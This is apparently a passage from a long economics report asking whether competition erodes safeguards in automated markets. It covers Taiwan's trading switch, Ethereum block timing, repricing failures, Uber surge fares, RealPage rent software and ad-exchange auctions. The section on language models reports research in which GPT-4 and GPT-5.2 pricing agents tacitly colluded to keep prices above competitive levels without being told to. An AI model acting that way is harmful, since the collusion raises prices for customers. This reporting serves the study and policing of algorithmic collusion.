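Taiwan provides a more direct test, though in reverse, because its exchange moved away from auctions. According to the Taipei Times (2020), it was the only major market that held auctions throughout regular trading. Between 2010 and 2014, the exchange gradually shortened the interval between auctions from 25 seconds to five. Twu and Wang (2018), in *Call auction frequency and market quality*, found that these reductions improved market quality overall, so long intervals do make a market worse in some ways. On 23 March 2020, the exchange stopped holding auctions except at the opening and the close.

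*On the Effects of Continuous Trading* (Indriawan, Pascual and Shkilko, 2021) compared 100 large Taiwanese companies with similar companies in South Korea, where the trading system had not changed. The main comparison used the periods November 2019 to January 2020 and May to July 2020, which left out the worst of the pandemic panic.

| Measure | Change relative to South Korea |
|---|---|
| Market makers' losses to faster or better-informed traders | +36.4% |
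| What market makers keep for other costs and profit | −10.9% |
| Effective spread | +5.1% |
| Trading volume | +5.8% |
| Price volatility | +5.4% |

Budish and colleagues had predicted the first result. The second partly offset it, perhaps because market makers could now adjust their holdings at any moment instead of every five seconds. In the least traded third of the companies, the two effects cancelled out, so investors paid about the same as before. Measures of how accurately prices reflected information gave mixed results.

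The increase in the total cost of trading is less certain than the increase in market makers' losses. The first two estimates, applied to the averages before the switch, imply a rise of 1.7 basis points and a fall of 1.9, which would leave the total slightly lower. The estimates need not add up exactly, because the researchers rescaled each measure before comparing it. The simple average of the total cost, without the comparison to South Korea, did rise, from about 22.4 to 23.5 basis points.

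Citadel Securities' *Market Lens Continuous Trading vs Frequent Batch Auction* (2022) reached the opposite conclusion about costs. It compared Taiwan with Hong Kong and reported narrower spreads, more stable prices and higher volume after the switch. Citadel Securities is one of the largest high-frequency market makers, so it has a strong interest in continuous trading. Indriawan and colleagues had no such interest, matched each company individually, and found that their results were similar across several periods. Their study is the better evidence, but it is not conclusive because it covers a single switch at the start of a pandemic.

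Taiwan is also an unusual place to look for sniping because it taxes share sales. Sellers pay 30 basis points, or 15 for market making, while the average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth only about 1.2 basis points. Snipers in Taiwan therefore need much larger price moves to make a profit. Some of the market makers' extra losses may have come from traders who were better informed rather than just faster.

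### Why exchanges keep continuous trading

The economists Eric Budish, Robin Lee and John Shim explained why an exchange might not introduce auctions, even if they would save investors money and so attract customers. Exchanges sell speed, in the form of fast data feeds and space for a trading firm's computers next to the matching engine. According to a16z crypto's *High-frequency trading and the design of financial markets*, a summary of a talk by Budish, modern stock exchanges make money from data and speed rather than trading fees. An exchange that ended the race for speed would make its own products less valuable. It might win investors at first, but its rivals could copy the auctions, and then none of them would have much speed left to sell.

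Indriawan and colleagues give trading fees more weight, but their argument leads to the same conclusion. Trading volume rose in Taiwan even though trading apparently became more expensive, and they attribute the increase to latency arbitrage. An exchange that earns a fee on each trade benefits from that extra volume whether or not investors benefit.

The actions of exchanges are consistent with both explanations. Cboe won approval in 2021 to hold auctions on BYX, one of its smaller US exchanges, but planned to keep continuous trading there as well. Taiwan's exchange had few domestic rivals but still gave up its auctions. In *Continuous trading was launched in the Taiwan capital market* (2024), it cited greater efficiency and transparency.

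IEX, a partial exception, entered the market with a delay as its main attraction and has survived, but with only a few per cent of US share trading. Its experience fits Schelling's idea that a small group can gain from restraint even when most others don't join it. Requiring every exchange to hold auctions would remove the fear of losing business to faster domestic rivals, but Taiwan's mixed results give regulators reason to test the rule on a few shares first.

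### Block delays on Ethereum

On the Ethereum blockchain, the incentive is to act late. The blockchain is a record of transactions that many computers maintain together. Validators put up a deposit for the right to add to it. Every 12 seconds, the system picks one validator to propose a block of new transactions, and others vote on whether they have received a valid block.

Under the rules, the proposer should publish its block at the start of its 12 seconds. The voters wait up to four seconds for the block to travel across the network. But a proposer can earn extra money by choosing and ordering transactions to its own advantage, and this income tends to grow as more transactions arrive. The proposer can therefore profit by delaying publication, which uses up some of the four seconds.

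*Let Leaders Play Games* (2026) models a proposer's choice of when to release a block as a balance between the extra income from waiting and the risk that too few voters receive the block in time. For example, suppose a prompt block earns 100 and a late one earns 110, but a late block has a 5% chance of failing and earning nothing. Waiting then earns 104.5 on average, and it remains more profitable unless the chance of failure is above about 9%. This calculation leaves out the harm to everyone else from a less reliable network.

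*Time is Money* (2023) found that proposers could earn more by delaying their blocks, but that they were not yet delaying them for that purpose. The four seconds are a better example of a safety margin than the time traders lost, because Ethereum's designers included them deliberately. But the 2023 data do not show that competition had used them up.

*Timing Games in Responsive Consensus Protocols* (2025) examines systems that, unlike Ethereum, start the next block as soon as enough votes arrive. In these systems, a late block delays everyone, and validators can end up worse off because they collect the ordinary reward for each block less often. The paper describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, the same structure as the two-broker game, and proposes paying validators more for prompt blocks. A large enough bonus would make publishing on time more profitable even for a validator that expects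 the others to delay.

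## Pricing software in shops and petrol stations

Online shops and petrol stations also use software that reacts to rivals, but they have more time to react than trading firms do. A bookseller loses almost nothing by spending ten minutes looking at a price. Many sellers still use a pricing algorithm, which is software that sets or recommends prices from data on demand and rivals. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) cites research which found that more than a third of vendors in a sample of best-selling Amazon items had automated their prices by 2015.

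Automated pricing can remove the human check for absurd prices, or the restraint a seller might show in an emergency. It can also harm customers by weakening competition between sellers.

### A $23 million book about flies

In spring 2011, two Amazon sellers were each asking more than $1.7 million for a new copy of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Used copies started at $35.54. The biologist Michael Eisen watched the prices rise and worked out the two pricing rules behind them, as he described in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*.

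1. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook.
2. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price.

The product of the two multipliers is about 1.268, so each daily round raised both prices by about 27%. At that rate, prices double every three days, and bordeebook's price would rise from $134.97 to $23.7 million in 51 days.

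Prices rise without limit when the product of the two sellers' multipliers is above 1 and shrink towards zero when it is below 1. If bordeebook had added only 0.1% to profnath's price, the product would have been 0.9993 and both prices would have drifted down. Neither seller could have seen the problem from its own rule alone.

Both rules made some commercial sense. Profnath wanted to be slightly cheaper than its rival. Eisen suspected that bordeebook didn't own a copy and would buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more to make a profit. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day profnath's price fell to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97.

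Competition explains why profnath undercut its rival, but not why neither seller had a price ceiling. A ceiling of $500 would have lost them no sales. Many commercial pricing tools let sellers set minimum and maximum prices, as Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) note in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*. The lack of a ceiling looks like neglect, so this case doesn't support the claim that competition removes safety margins.

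### Goods sold for a penny

A more expensive failure began at about 7 p.m. on 12 December 2014, when a tool called RepricerExpress cut the prices of some goods on Amazon's UK site to as little as 1p for roughly an hour. *Online sellers badly hit after Amazon 1p glitch* (Channel 4 News, 2014) reported that one video games seller shipped goods worth £10,990.78 for which customers had paid £146.59. Fortune (2014) reported losses of up to $30,000.

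Fortune described the fault as a self-reinforcing loop, but Channel 4 News reported three days later that the cause was still unclear. Such a loop would be the reverse of the one that inflated the book's price. If two sellers each undercut the other by 1%, each round multiplies the price by 0.9801, and a £20 game falls to a penny after about 380 rounds. A minimum price that the software could not override would stop the fall.

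Amazon said it cancelled the vast majority of the orders, which was possible because goods take time to pack and send. It could not cancel orders that had already gone out, and one seller reported that the cancelled orders were those not marked for urgent shipping. Online shops compete on fast delivery, so competition may have shortened a useful delay. This is weak evidence that competition removes safety margins, because nobody had designed the delay as a safeguard and the original fault was in the software.

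The sellers bore the losses at first, and it was unclear how much compensation they would get. The software company therefore had less reason to prevent the fault than if it had been certain to pay for all the damage.

### Surge fares in an emergency

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. As people hurried to leave the area, fares on the ride-hailing service Uber reportedly rose to four times their earlier level (CNN Money, 2014). Uber's software raises fares automatically when people request more rides than the available cars can provide. The company calls this surge pricing.

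Uber's staff did not turn off surge pricing immediately, which Curran (2014) called "the wrong decision" in the company's public statement, *An Apology*. Uber then offered free rides out of the area and refunded the higher fares.

Uber defends surge pricing by arguing that higher fares attract drivers. Suppose 100 people or groups each want a car to leave, and 40 cars are nearby. If a fourfold fare brings 30 more cars, 30 more of them can leave. If police have closed the roads and no more cars can come, the same 40 leave and pay four times as much. The software can measure the shortage of cars but may have no information about its cause.

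Five months earlier, Uber had agreed with New York to limit its emergency fares, after accusations of price gouging during Hurricane Sandy. Fox Business reported in *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* that the agreement was to last three years and applied a state law from the late 1970s, when heating oil prices were rising. Snyder (2014), in *Emergency in New York?*, reported that Uber planned a similar policy across the United States.

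In an emergency, Uber could charge no more than its fourth-highest price from the previous 60 days, according to Fox Business. If the highest multiples of the normal fare in that period were 9, 6, 4 and 2.8, the cap would be 2.8.

Uber announced a cap of 2.8 times the base fare for a winter storm in January 2015. Mediaite's *NYC Brokers Deal with Uber to Cap Surge Pricing, Warns Other Companies* contrasted this with multiples of up to 9 at other busy times. A ride with a $15 base fare would cost at most $42 under the cap, compared with $135 at a multiple of 9. The cap protected passengers from the highest fares, but these figures don't show whether it also left them with fewer cars.

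Somebody also has to recognise the emergency. Fortune (2016) reported that passengers complained about surge fares again after a bomb exploded in New York's Chelsea district in September 2016, and that Uber appeared to be refunding them.

There is little sign that competition removed Uber's restraint. A company with no rivals would also have reason to charge more when people urgently need to travel. In the same week as the New York agreement, Uber was temporarily cutting its ordinary fares there to compete with taxis. Passengers were most exposed to high fares when they had few alternatives.

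Online prices of masks and hand sanitiser rose steeply when the Covid-19 pandemic began in early 2020. The economists Luís Cabral and Lei Xu found that new mask sellers on Amazon charged much more than established ones, which had a reputation to protect. This supports the view that markets can reward restraint, though only among sellers who expect to stay in business. Amazon removed listings and suspended sellers, and US states enforced their price-gouging laws. It is hard to know how much of the increase software caused, because people can raise prices just as easily.

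### Programs that learned to punish price cuts

Tacit collusion means sellers holding prices above the competitive level without any agreement. Calvano and colleagues tested whether simple learning programs would do this without being told to and with no way to communicate except through their prices.

The programs used a method called Q-learning. Each one kept a table of values, with one value for each price it could charge in each situation. In the main experiment, two firms chose from 15 prices and remembered only the last price that each had charged. That gave 15 × 15 = 225 situations and 225 × 15 = 3,375 values. After each period, the program updated one value:

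new value = (1 − α) × old value + α × (profit + δ × best value in the next situation)

The experiment they analysed most closely used a learning rate, α, of 0.15 and a weight on the future, δ, of 0.95. If the old value is 6, the profit is 0.30 and the best value in the next situation is 6.2, the new value is about 6.03. The programs chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest value.

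After training, two programs earned on average 85% of the extra profit possible from collusion. On this scale, 0% is the profit under ordinary competition and 100% is what a monopolist who owned both firms would earn. The average fell to 64% with three firms and 56% with four.

High prices alone could mean that the programs had learned badly, so the researchers forced one of them to cut its price for a single period. When both had been charging 1.78, the other program cut its own price to about 1.54 in response. Prices then climbed back, usually within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the first program's long-run profit by 3–4% on average. When the researchers removed the programs' memory, so they could not respond to a cut, most of the extra profit disappeared. These results are strong evidence that the threat of punishment kept prices high.

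The main criticism is that the programs learned far too slowly. With typical settings, they needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take eight years in a shop that changed its price every five minutes. A rival could exploit the program's mistakes in the meantime.

Calvano and colleagues replied that prices begin to rise much earlier and that firms can train programs in simulations. But a program trained with one rival did not immediately collude with another. When the researchers gave trained programs new partners, the extra profit fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. In a separate test, the extra profit fell below 60% when a competitor entered and left the market at random.

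### Petrol stations in Germany

Pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in Germany in 2017, and the government collects and publishes the stations' prices. Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) used these data in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* to study how the software affected margins, the gap between a station's price and its costs.

The four economists did not know which petrol stations had adopted pricing software, so they inferred it from sudden changes in how often a station altered its prices, how quickly it responded to rivals, and how it reacted to crude oil prices and the weather. They counted a station as an adopter if at least two of these changed abruptly within four weeks. About 20% of stations met this test, mostly in the summer of 2017. Two of the economists, Robert Clark and Daniel Ershov, explained the method in a 2023 article.

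Stations that adopt software may differ from others in ways that also affect their margins. To account for this, the researchers used the share of each brand's stations that had adopted it, assuming that headquarters often encourages or subsidises new technology. They estimated that adoption raised margins by about 15%, and by much more where a station had local rivals. In markets with two or three stations, margins were almost 40% higher where all had adopted than where none had. On a margin of 8 cents a litre, a 40% increase would add €1.60 to the cost of 50 litres.

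The software could have raised margins by predicting demand better, but then a station without rivals should have gained as much. Where all stations had adopted the software, each was also more likely to match a rival's price cut immediately, but no more likely to follow an increase. A price cut wins few customers if rivals match it immediately.

The study's weakness is that the researchers inferred which stations had adopted the software. A new manager or a change in a brand's pricing policy could also alter two of the four measures at once. If a brand changed its policy when it introduced the software, the method could confuse the two effects. The estimates have also changed since an earlier working paper by Assad and the same colleagues, which put the average effect at 9% and the effect where both of two stations adopted at 28%. All the estimates point in the same direction, so the finding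 that the software softened competition is more convincing than any single figure. Clark and Ershov knew of no direct evidence that any fuel company or software supplier had behaved anticompetitively.

### A fast shop and a slow one

Software can also raise prices without learning anything. The economists Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay studied large online retailers of allergy drugs and found that some could change prices much more often than others. The faster retailers tended to charge less for the same products. Brown and MacKay argued that this difference in speed can still raise every retailer's prices.

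Suppose two shops have no costs, and each sells 12 − 2 × its own price + 1.5 × its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges £4.80 and earns about £46. Now suppose one shop can change its price only once a week, while the other responds within minutes. The slow shop knows that its rival will soon respond to any price cut with one of its own, so it gains less from cutting. It charges £5.74 and the fast shop charges £5.15. Customers pay more at both shops, and profits rise to about £47 for the slow shop and £53 for the fast one.

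In this example, the slow shop has no reason to catch up, because if both were equally fast and set prices at the same time, its profit would fall back to £46. Trading firms, by contrast, had to speed up.

An antitrust case involving petrol retailers suggests that unequal information can have a similar effect. Under a settlement, one firm lost access to detailed, frequent data on its rivals' prices, while the others kept it. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues (2023) found in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* that price competition weakened afterwards. The firm without the data could no longer respond quickly to its rivals, which in effect committed it to its prices. A remedy that slows only one competitor can therefore make customers worse off.

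### Language models as price setters

The main objection to the Q-learning experiments does not apply to language models, because they come already trained. Fish and colleagues put two GPT-4 agents in the same kind of market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each agent set prices for one firm over 300 periods. It had access to prices from the last 100 periods, along with its own sales and profits, and it wrote notes to itself for the next period. Its instructions were to maximise long-run profit, and they did not mention collusion or the fact that the rival was also a program.

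The researchers tried two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. One repeated that profit was important, and the other pointed out that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Prices ended up well above the competitive level of 1.47 under both. The average price was about 1.69 under the second set and much higher under the first, where profits were also close to a monopolist's.

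To find out why, the researchers reset the market to an earlier point and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then charged more, and it charged less when they inserted a sentence about undercutting. Each change moved the price by about 5% of the markup a monopolist would charge, so avoiding a price war explains only part of the result. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned a price war.

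In February 2026, the team repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, using the instructions that stressed profit. The average price was 1.79, compared with 1.92 for a monopolist. The agents earned about 43% of the possible extra profit from collusion, only half of what Calvano's pairs of programs achieved. But the language models did it within 300 periods, which is under two weeks for a shop that changes its price every hour.

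The experiment was limited to a simple market in which customers' behaviour followed a fixed formula and no new competitor could enter, but the results held when demand varied at random and when one firm's product was better. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found a related pattern among agents that chose quantities of several products. They divided the market between them without being instructed to. Agents that run whole businesses may also be able to exchange messages, which would give them another way to coordinate.

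Competition had some effect on the agents' restraint. When one agent was told to focus on profit and its rival was told about undercutting, the rival charged less and earned more. A firm that noticed this might rewrite its instructions to encourage undercutting, which would be good for customers. But prices stayed above the competitive level even when both agents were told about undercutting.

A smaller test by the same team shows how choosing models by profit could remove caution. Before the main experiment, the researchers asked several models to set prices for a firm without competitors. Two of three runs with Claude 2.1 stopped because the model refused, in one case saying that its advice could "take advantage of consumers". The team chose GPT-4, which found the most profitable price every time. Claude 2.1 also failed to find that price in its one completed run, so caution was not its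 only problem. Firms that choose models by profit would probably make the same choice, and would lose any scruples the rejected model had.

### Laws against collusion without an agreement

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Clark and Ershov explain that a firm that adopts pricing software on its own would not break the law in most jurisdictions, even if prices rise as a result.

In 2025 California passed a law, in force since January 2026, that bans using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to follow the prices it sets. The law is aimed at software that several competitors use and that draws on competitors' data, such as landlords' rent-setting tools. It probably doesn't cover two shops that each run their own program with no agreement between them. New York now requires many sellers to tell customers when an algorithm has used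 their personal data to set a price, but this rule doesn't limit the price itself.

US officials have also warned firms not to blame their software. Fish and colleagues report that in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that "'The model did it' is not compliance". Asking a model whether it would collude is little use to a firm trying to comply. In October 2024 ChatGPT told the researchers that it would not help sellers collude, although GPT-4 agents had already kept prices high in the researchers' experiment.

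Calvano and colleagues suggested that authorities test suspect programs in simulated markets. An investigator could force a price cut, as the researchers did, and see whether the program punishes it. This is a better test than high prices alone, which can have innocent causes. With language models, the investigator would need the exact instructions the firm gave the model, because a small change in wording can alter prices considerably.

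### Restraint that harms customers

The pricing cases give little support to the claim that competition removes safety margins. Competition on delivery speed may have left some sellers too little time to cancel penny orders. But the sellers in the book case lacked price limits that would have cost almost nothing to keep, and surge fares rose when passengers had few alternatives.

The damage from tacit collusion comes from too little competition. Two sellers face the same kind of choice as the two brokers, but here the restraint that competition removes is keeping prices high, and customers benefit when it ends.

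Software can make it easier for sellers to avoid undercutting each other, because a rival can see a price cut and respond within minutes. A broker's rivals, however, may never notice that it has dropped its risk checks. Automated competitors may therefore find it easier to cooperate on high prices than on safety.

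## Rent-setting software and the judgement of letting agents

Most online shops can see only the prices their rivals publish. RealPage, a Texas company that sells rent-setting software to many of the largest US landlords, also collected its clients' private records and used one landlord's records to recommend rents to another.

Before landlords had rent-setting software, letting agents had a good deal of say over rents. They could ask a reliable tenant for a smaller increase, or discount a flat next to a building site. Tenants valued this discretion because it could save them money, although an agent could also use it to favour some tenants over others.

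### How the software set a rent

The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the proposed settlement of the department's August 2024 lawsuit against RealPage. It describes how two of the company's products, YieldStar and AI Revenue Management, worked.

1. RealPage collected data from the programs landlords use to run their buildings. The data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers, tenants' answers to those offers and forecasts of how many flats would be occupied.
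2. It used the data to train statistical models. In AI Revenue Management, one model predicted how likely a prospective tenant was to apply for a flat in a given building, and two others predicted whether current tenants would renew.
3. The software combined these predictions with the number of leases the landlord wanted to sign and with data on competing buildings.
4. It then recommended a rent for each type of flat and a price for each unit.

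ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, investigated RealPage in 2022 and reported that its software suggested new prices daily. Landlords could not look up what any one rival had submitted, but the software had data on the rents tenants actually paid, which can differ from advertised rents.

Several features made low rents less likely. The software used rivals' data to calculate a floor and a ceiling for each rent. According to the Justice Department, it would not recommend a rent below the floor but could recommend one above the ceiling. For example, with a floor of $1,400 and a ceiling of $1,800, it would raise a calculated rent of $1,330 to $1,400 but could leave one of $1,890 unchanged. The software also raised the recommended rent for a type of flat once enough of those flats were let to meet the target occupancy.

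Landlords could also turn on automatic acceptance, so that recommended rents took effect without approval. Staff who wanted a different rent had to ask for one. ProPublica later reported on a tenants' lawsuit alleging that the software recorded which employees had asked to depart from its prices, and that some employees' pay depended partly on compliance. One leasing manager said that RealPage had "barely budged" when asked to lower rents that were far too high. No court has ruled on these allegations, because RealPage settled.

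### What the company said about lenient staff

Jeffrey Roper, one of YieldStar's main developers, told ProPublica that agents were often peers of the people they were renting to and hesitated to push rents up. "We said there's way too much empathy going on here," he said, giving this as one of the reasons for moving pricing decisions off-site. Another RealPage executive, Andrew Bowen, said that few property managers would raise rents by 10% or more in a month if they had to do it by hand.

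An early trial in Houston supported Roper's view that agents were charging too little. Camden Property Trust, a large landlord, had townhouses beside a street closed for construction, and its staff wanted to lower the rents. YieldStar recommended raising them, and the townhouses let for significantly more than the staff had expected.

Higher rents also drove tenants out. Camden's chief executive, Ric Campo, told a trade publication that the share of tenants leaving had risen by about 15 percentage points in 2006, after the company adopted YieldStar. Revenue still grew by 7.4%. He said the result of "driving revenue and pushing people out" was $10 million in income. When ProPublica reminded him of the remark, he said it sounded awful and did not reflect how he saw tenants now.

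Staff sometimes successfully challenged the software's recommendations. Nicole Lott managed a building near Dallas where YieldStar recommended steep rent increases and new lettings almost stopped. She and her colleagues asked for a review, and the landlord raised rents more gradually. She thought the staff had been right in some cases and possibly wrong in others.

### RealPage's defence

RealPage argues that it only recommends rents, which landlords can refuse. Former employees told ProPublica that clients adopted as many as 90% of the recommended rents, but Bloomberg Government's *Thoma Bravo’s RealPage Sued by US in Rental Collusion Case* quotes a company statement that clients accept fewer than half. The two figures may count different things. If the software recommends $1,600 and the manager charges $1,590, the manager has rejected the recommendation but has still largely followed it.

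RealPage also says that its software lowers rents when demand falls. After settling with the government, it argued that using rents from actual leases had lowered rents, because actual rents are typically below advertised ones (National Mortgage Professional, *RealPage Settles With Justice Department In Software Steering Suit*, 2025). It told ProPublica that landlords who set rents by hand usually call competitors to ask what they charge, which could itself lead to collusion.

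Campo blamed high rents on strong demand and too few homes. He is right that a shortage matters. In some US cities, rents nearly doubled in the decade before the pandemic, and estimates of the software's effect are far too small to explain that increase.

### Estimates of the effect on rents and occupancy

The economists Sophie Calder-Wang and Gi Heung Kim identified which property managers had adopted pricing software and compared their buildings with others in the same markets between 2005 and 2019. Managers using the software raised rents more than others did in good times and accepted more empty flats. In bad times they cut rents more and filled more flats. This supports RealPage's claim that the software responds to demand in both directions.

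But more responsive pricing did not explain everything. Calder-Wang and Kim used a model of the rental market to test whether each landlord maximised only its own profit or whether landlords using the same software also took account of each other's profits. The second explanation fitted the data better, and they estimated that this coordination added about $25 a month to the rent of an affected flat.

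In December 2024, the White House Council of Economic Advisers estimated that rent-setting software added $70 a month to the rent of the average flat priced with it, or $3.8 billion in total for 2023. On a flat that costs $1,500 a month, the two estimates are increases of about 2% and 5%. Both depend on a model of what landlords would have charged without coordination, which nobody can observe. The White House figure is also for a later year, when rents were much higher.

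RealPage told landlords on its website that its YieldStar software could help them "outperform the market 3% to 7%", according to ProPublica. As the seller, RealPage had reason to exaggerate, and a landlord can beat the market by pricing well without coordinating with others.

Steve Winn, the company's former chief executive, told investors about a client with more than 40,000 flats that had been trying to keep 97% or 98% of them occupied in some markets. He said that with YieldStar the client operated at 95% and its revenue rose by 3% to 4%. If all the revenue came from rent, the average rent must have risen by 5% to 7%, though some of that increase may have happened anyway.

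ProPublica also compared two buildings in the Belltown neighbourhood of Seattle. In one, whose owner had adopted YieldStar, rents rose by 42% in about ten years, compared with 33% for similar buildings downtown. One couple in the YieldStar building faced an increase of a third in one year. Six blocks away, a tenant in a building that did not use such software was asked for 3.9% more. The comparison is only an illustration, because the first building had 320 flats and the second was a 74-flat block from 1923.

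### Who removed the agents' discretion

The loss of discretion has two possible explanations. One is that RealPage designed its software to remove it, which reduced competition between landlords. The other is that landlords had to adopt the software because those who kept pricing by hand would have fallen behind.

Suppose two landlords own similar buildings, each with 100 flats at $1,500 a month. Each lets 97 flats and earns $145,500 a month. If only one raises the rent to $1,600, that landlord loses tenants to the other, lets only 88 flats and earns $140,800. If both raise the rent to $1,600, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so each landlord lets 95 flats and earns $152,000.

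A landlord loses by raising the rent alone, whereas a broker in the two-broker game gained by dropping its checks alone. Competition therefore protects tenants until both landlords raise rents together, which a supplier that advises both can bring about. Roper complained to ProPublica that "if you have idiots undervaluing, it costs the whole system". In Belltown, the ten largest property managers ran 70% of the flats, and all ten used RealPage's software in at least some of their buildings.

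A landlord that keeps its old rent also does well when its neighbour raises the rent. If it picks up two of the neighbour's former tenants, it lets 99 flats and earns $148,500, more than before. It would earn even more by raising its own rent, so it has a reason to follow, but it isn't forced to. A careful broker, by contrast, lost half its earnings when its rival dropped its checks.

The second explanation still has some support. The Houston townhouses show that a landlord could sometimes earn more by raising rents on its own, because its staff had been charging too little. Owners who earn more can pay more for their next building, and firms backed by Wall Street investors were among the most eager adopters. But a landlord could evidently survive without the software. Tami Drougas, who managed the older Seattle building, told ProPublica that such software "takes the humanity out of what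 we do" and that low turnover kept her expenses down.

Landlords could once choose a rival to RealPage's software, Lease Rent Options, which Donald Davidoff designed to work from public data because he worried about collusion. But users entered the data themselves, and the Justice Department said they had sometimes included rivals' private information. RealPage bought the program in 2017 after the department reviewed the deal and let it proceed. Roper said the purchase removed RealPage's only significant competitor.

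The case therefore mostly contradicts the claim that competition removes safety margins. Landlords wanted higher income, and a supplier offered a way to get it without relying on lenient staff. A landlord with no rivals would have wanted the same. Competition for investors' money may have helped the software to spread, but competition for tenants had made it risky to charge too much.

### What the settlements and bans forbid

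A federal judge in North Carolina approved the government's settlement with RealPage in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). RealPage did not admit wrongdoing, and North Carolina's own case against it was still active, according to the local broadcaster WSOC-TV.

The terms the Justice Department set out in November 2025 mainly concern data. RealPage may no longer use private data from competing landlords to calculate rents. It may train its models on such data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a current lease. The ban on using rivals' data to calculate rents has two exceptions. RealPage can use data from a different metropolitan area for a building with too little history, and it can make limited use of market surveys from before 30 September 2024.

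Other terms concern the software's bias towards higher rents. If a landlord lets recommendations go 5% above the ceiling, the landlord must also let them go 5% below the floor. In the earlier example, the software could then recommend $1,330. The landlord must choose that percentage and its own settings for automatic acceptance. RealPage cannot obstruct landlords who reject a recommendation or reward those who accept. A monitor will check compliance for three years. The judgment lasts seven years, although the government can end it after four.

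In *AAI Tunney Act Comments United States v. RealPage* (2026), the American Antitrust Institute asked how much competitor information landlords could still enter themselves, and why the software should be allowed to use it when setting rents. The government received eight public comments in all, and the Justice Department stood by the settlement in its *Response to Public Comments* (2026).

The government also sued six large landlords in January 2025. One of them, Cortland, agreed to a stricter rule on data than RealPage did. The Justice Department announced that Cortland's proposed settlement barred it from using competitors' sensitive data, even to train a model, and from using another company's pricing software without a court-appointed monitor. Courthouse News reported that Greystar, which manages over 820,000 homes, settled with the federal government and agreed to pay nine states $7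 million.

Tenants brought their own lawsuits against RealPage and about 50 landlords. Strupp (2026), in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*, reported that a court in Tennessee had approved the settlements. The fund covers people who rented in buildings licensed to use the software at any time from October 2018 to November 2025. The White House estimated the extra rent at $3.8 billion a year, so the fund of nearly $360 million equals about five weeks of it.

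In 2024, San Francisco became the first US city to ban the sale and use of software that sets rents with competitors' private data, and Philadelphia and other cities followed. New York State's broader law, in force since December 2025, covers software that combines data from several landlords to recommend rents, even if the data are public. RealPage sued to block the law, arguing that it restricts free speech.

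The pricing experiments showed that programs can keep prices high using only public prices, so a ban on sharing private data would not stop them from doing so. New York's wider ban might, but it could also prohibit software that helps a small landlord make sense of public advertisements.

None of these measures restores letting agents' discretion. The federal settlement protects a landlord's freedom to reject RealPage's recommendations, but the landlord can still accept them automatically and forbid staff to bargain.

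### Whether rents have changed

The settlements have changed what the software may do, but it is too early to tell whether they have changed rents. RealPage agreed to follow the federal terms from November 2025, before the judge approved them. Most US leases last 12 months, so many tenants have only recently signed their first lease under the new rules.

Comparing rents before and after a ban is a poor way to measure the software's effect. San Francisco's rents rose quickly in 2025, after its ban, but growing AI companies were also bringing well-paid workers to the city. A better test would compare buildings that had used the software with others nearby. Even that could understate the effect. If coordination had let neighbouring landlords charge more too, ending it would lower rents in both groups.

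## The move of ad exchanges to first-price auctions

While landlords who used the same rent-setting software competed less with each other, online ad exchanges came to compete more. Between 2017 and 2019, most of the largest exchanges switched from second-price auctions, which had made bidding simple and safe, to first-price auctions.

Ad exchanges auction the advertising space on a web page while the page loads. They have been popular since the exchange Right Media appeared in 2005. *Doubleclick Ad Exchange Auction* (Mansour, Muthukrishnan and Nisan, 2012) notes that their designers copied stock exchanges in many ways.

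### Selling a slot while the page loads

*Optimizing Floors in First Price Auctions* (2023), a study of Yahoo's advertising, describes the main steps of a sale.

1. Someone opens a page that has space for an ad, and the exchange starts an auction for that slot.
2. The exchange sends a bid request to programs that buy for advertisers. The request contains information about the slot, including data about the visitor, and a floor, which is the lowest price the publisher will accept.
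3. Each buying program estimates what the slot is worth to its advertisers and replies with a bid.
4. The exchange picks the highest bid, and the winner's ad appears on the page.

All this usually takes less than half a second, according to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026).

Most exchanges used to run second-price auctions, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid, or the floor price if that is higher. An advertiser's best bid in such an auction is exactly what the slot is worth to it, whatever the others bid. Suppose a slot is worth $5 per thousand views to an advertiser. If the best rival bid is $3, the advertiser pays $3 whether it bids $4 or $5, so the lower bid saves nothing. If the best rival bid is $4.50, bidding $4 loses a slot the advertiser could have bought for 50 cents less than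 it was worth. Bidding $6 instead of $5 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $5 and $6, and then the advertiser overpays.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. An advertiser that bids $5 for a slot worth $5 gains nothing by winning, so it has to bid less, and how much less depends on what it expects its rivals to bid. Under the second-price rule, an advertiser could safely bid the slot's full value without knowing anything about its rivals.

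### How header bidding made exchanges compete

In the mid-2010s many publishers began to offer each ad slot to several exchanges at once, a practice called header bidding. Code in the header of the page collected a price from each exchange before the publisher's ad server chose which ad to show. Each exchange still ran its own auction, but its price then had to beat those from the other exchanges.

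An exchange that runs a second-price auction is at a disadvantage when it competes with other exchanges for the same ad slot. Suppose exchange A has bids of $5 and $2, and exchange B has bids of $4 and $3. If both submit their second-highest bids to the publisher, A offers $2 and B offers $3, so B makes the sale even though A had the highest bid. If A switches to a first-price auction, it offers $5 and makes the sale.

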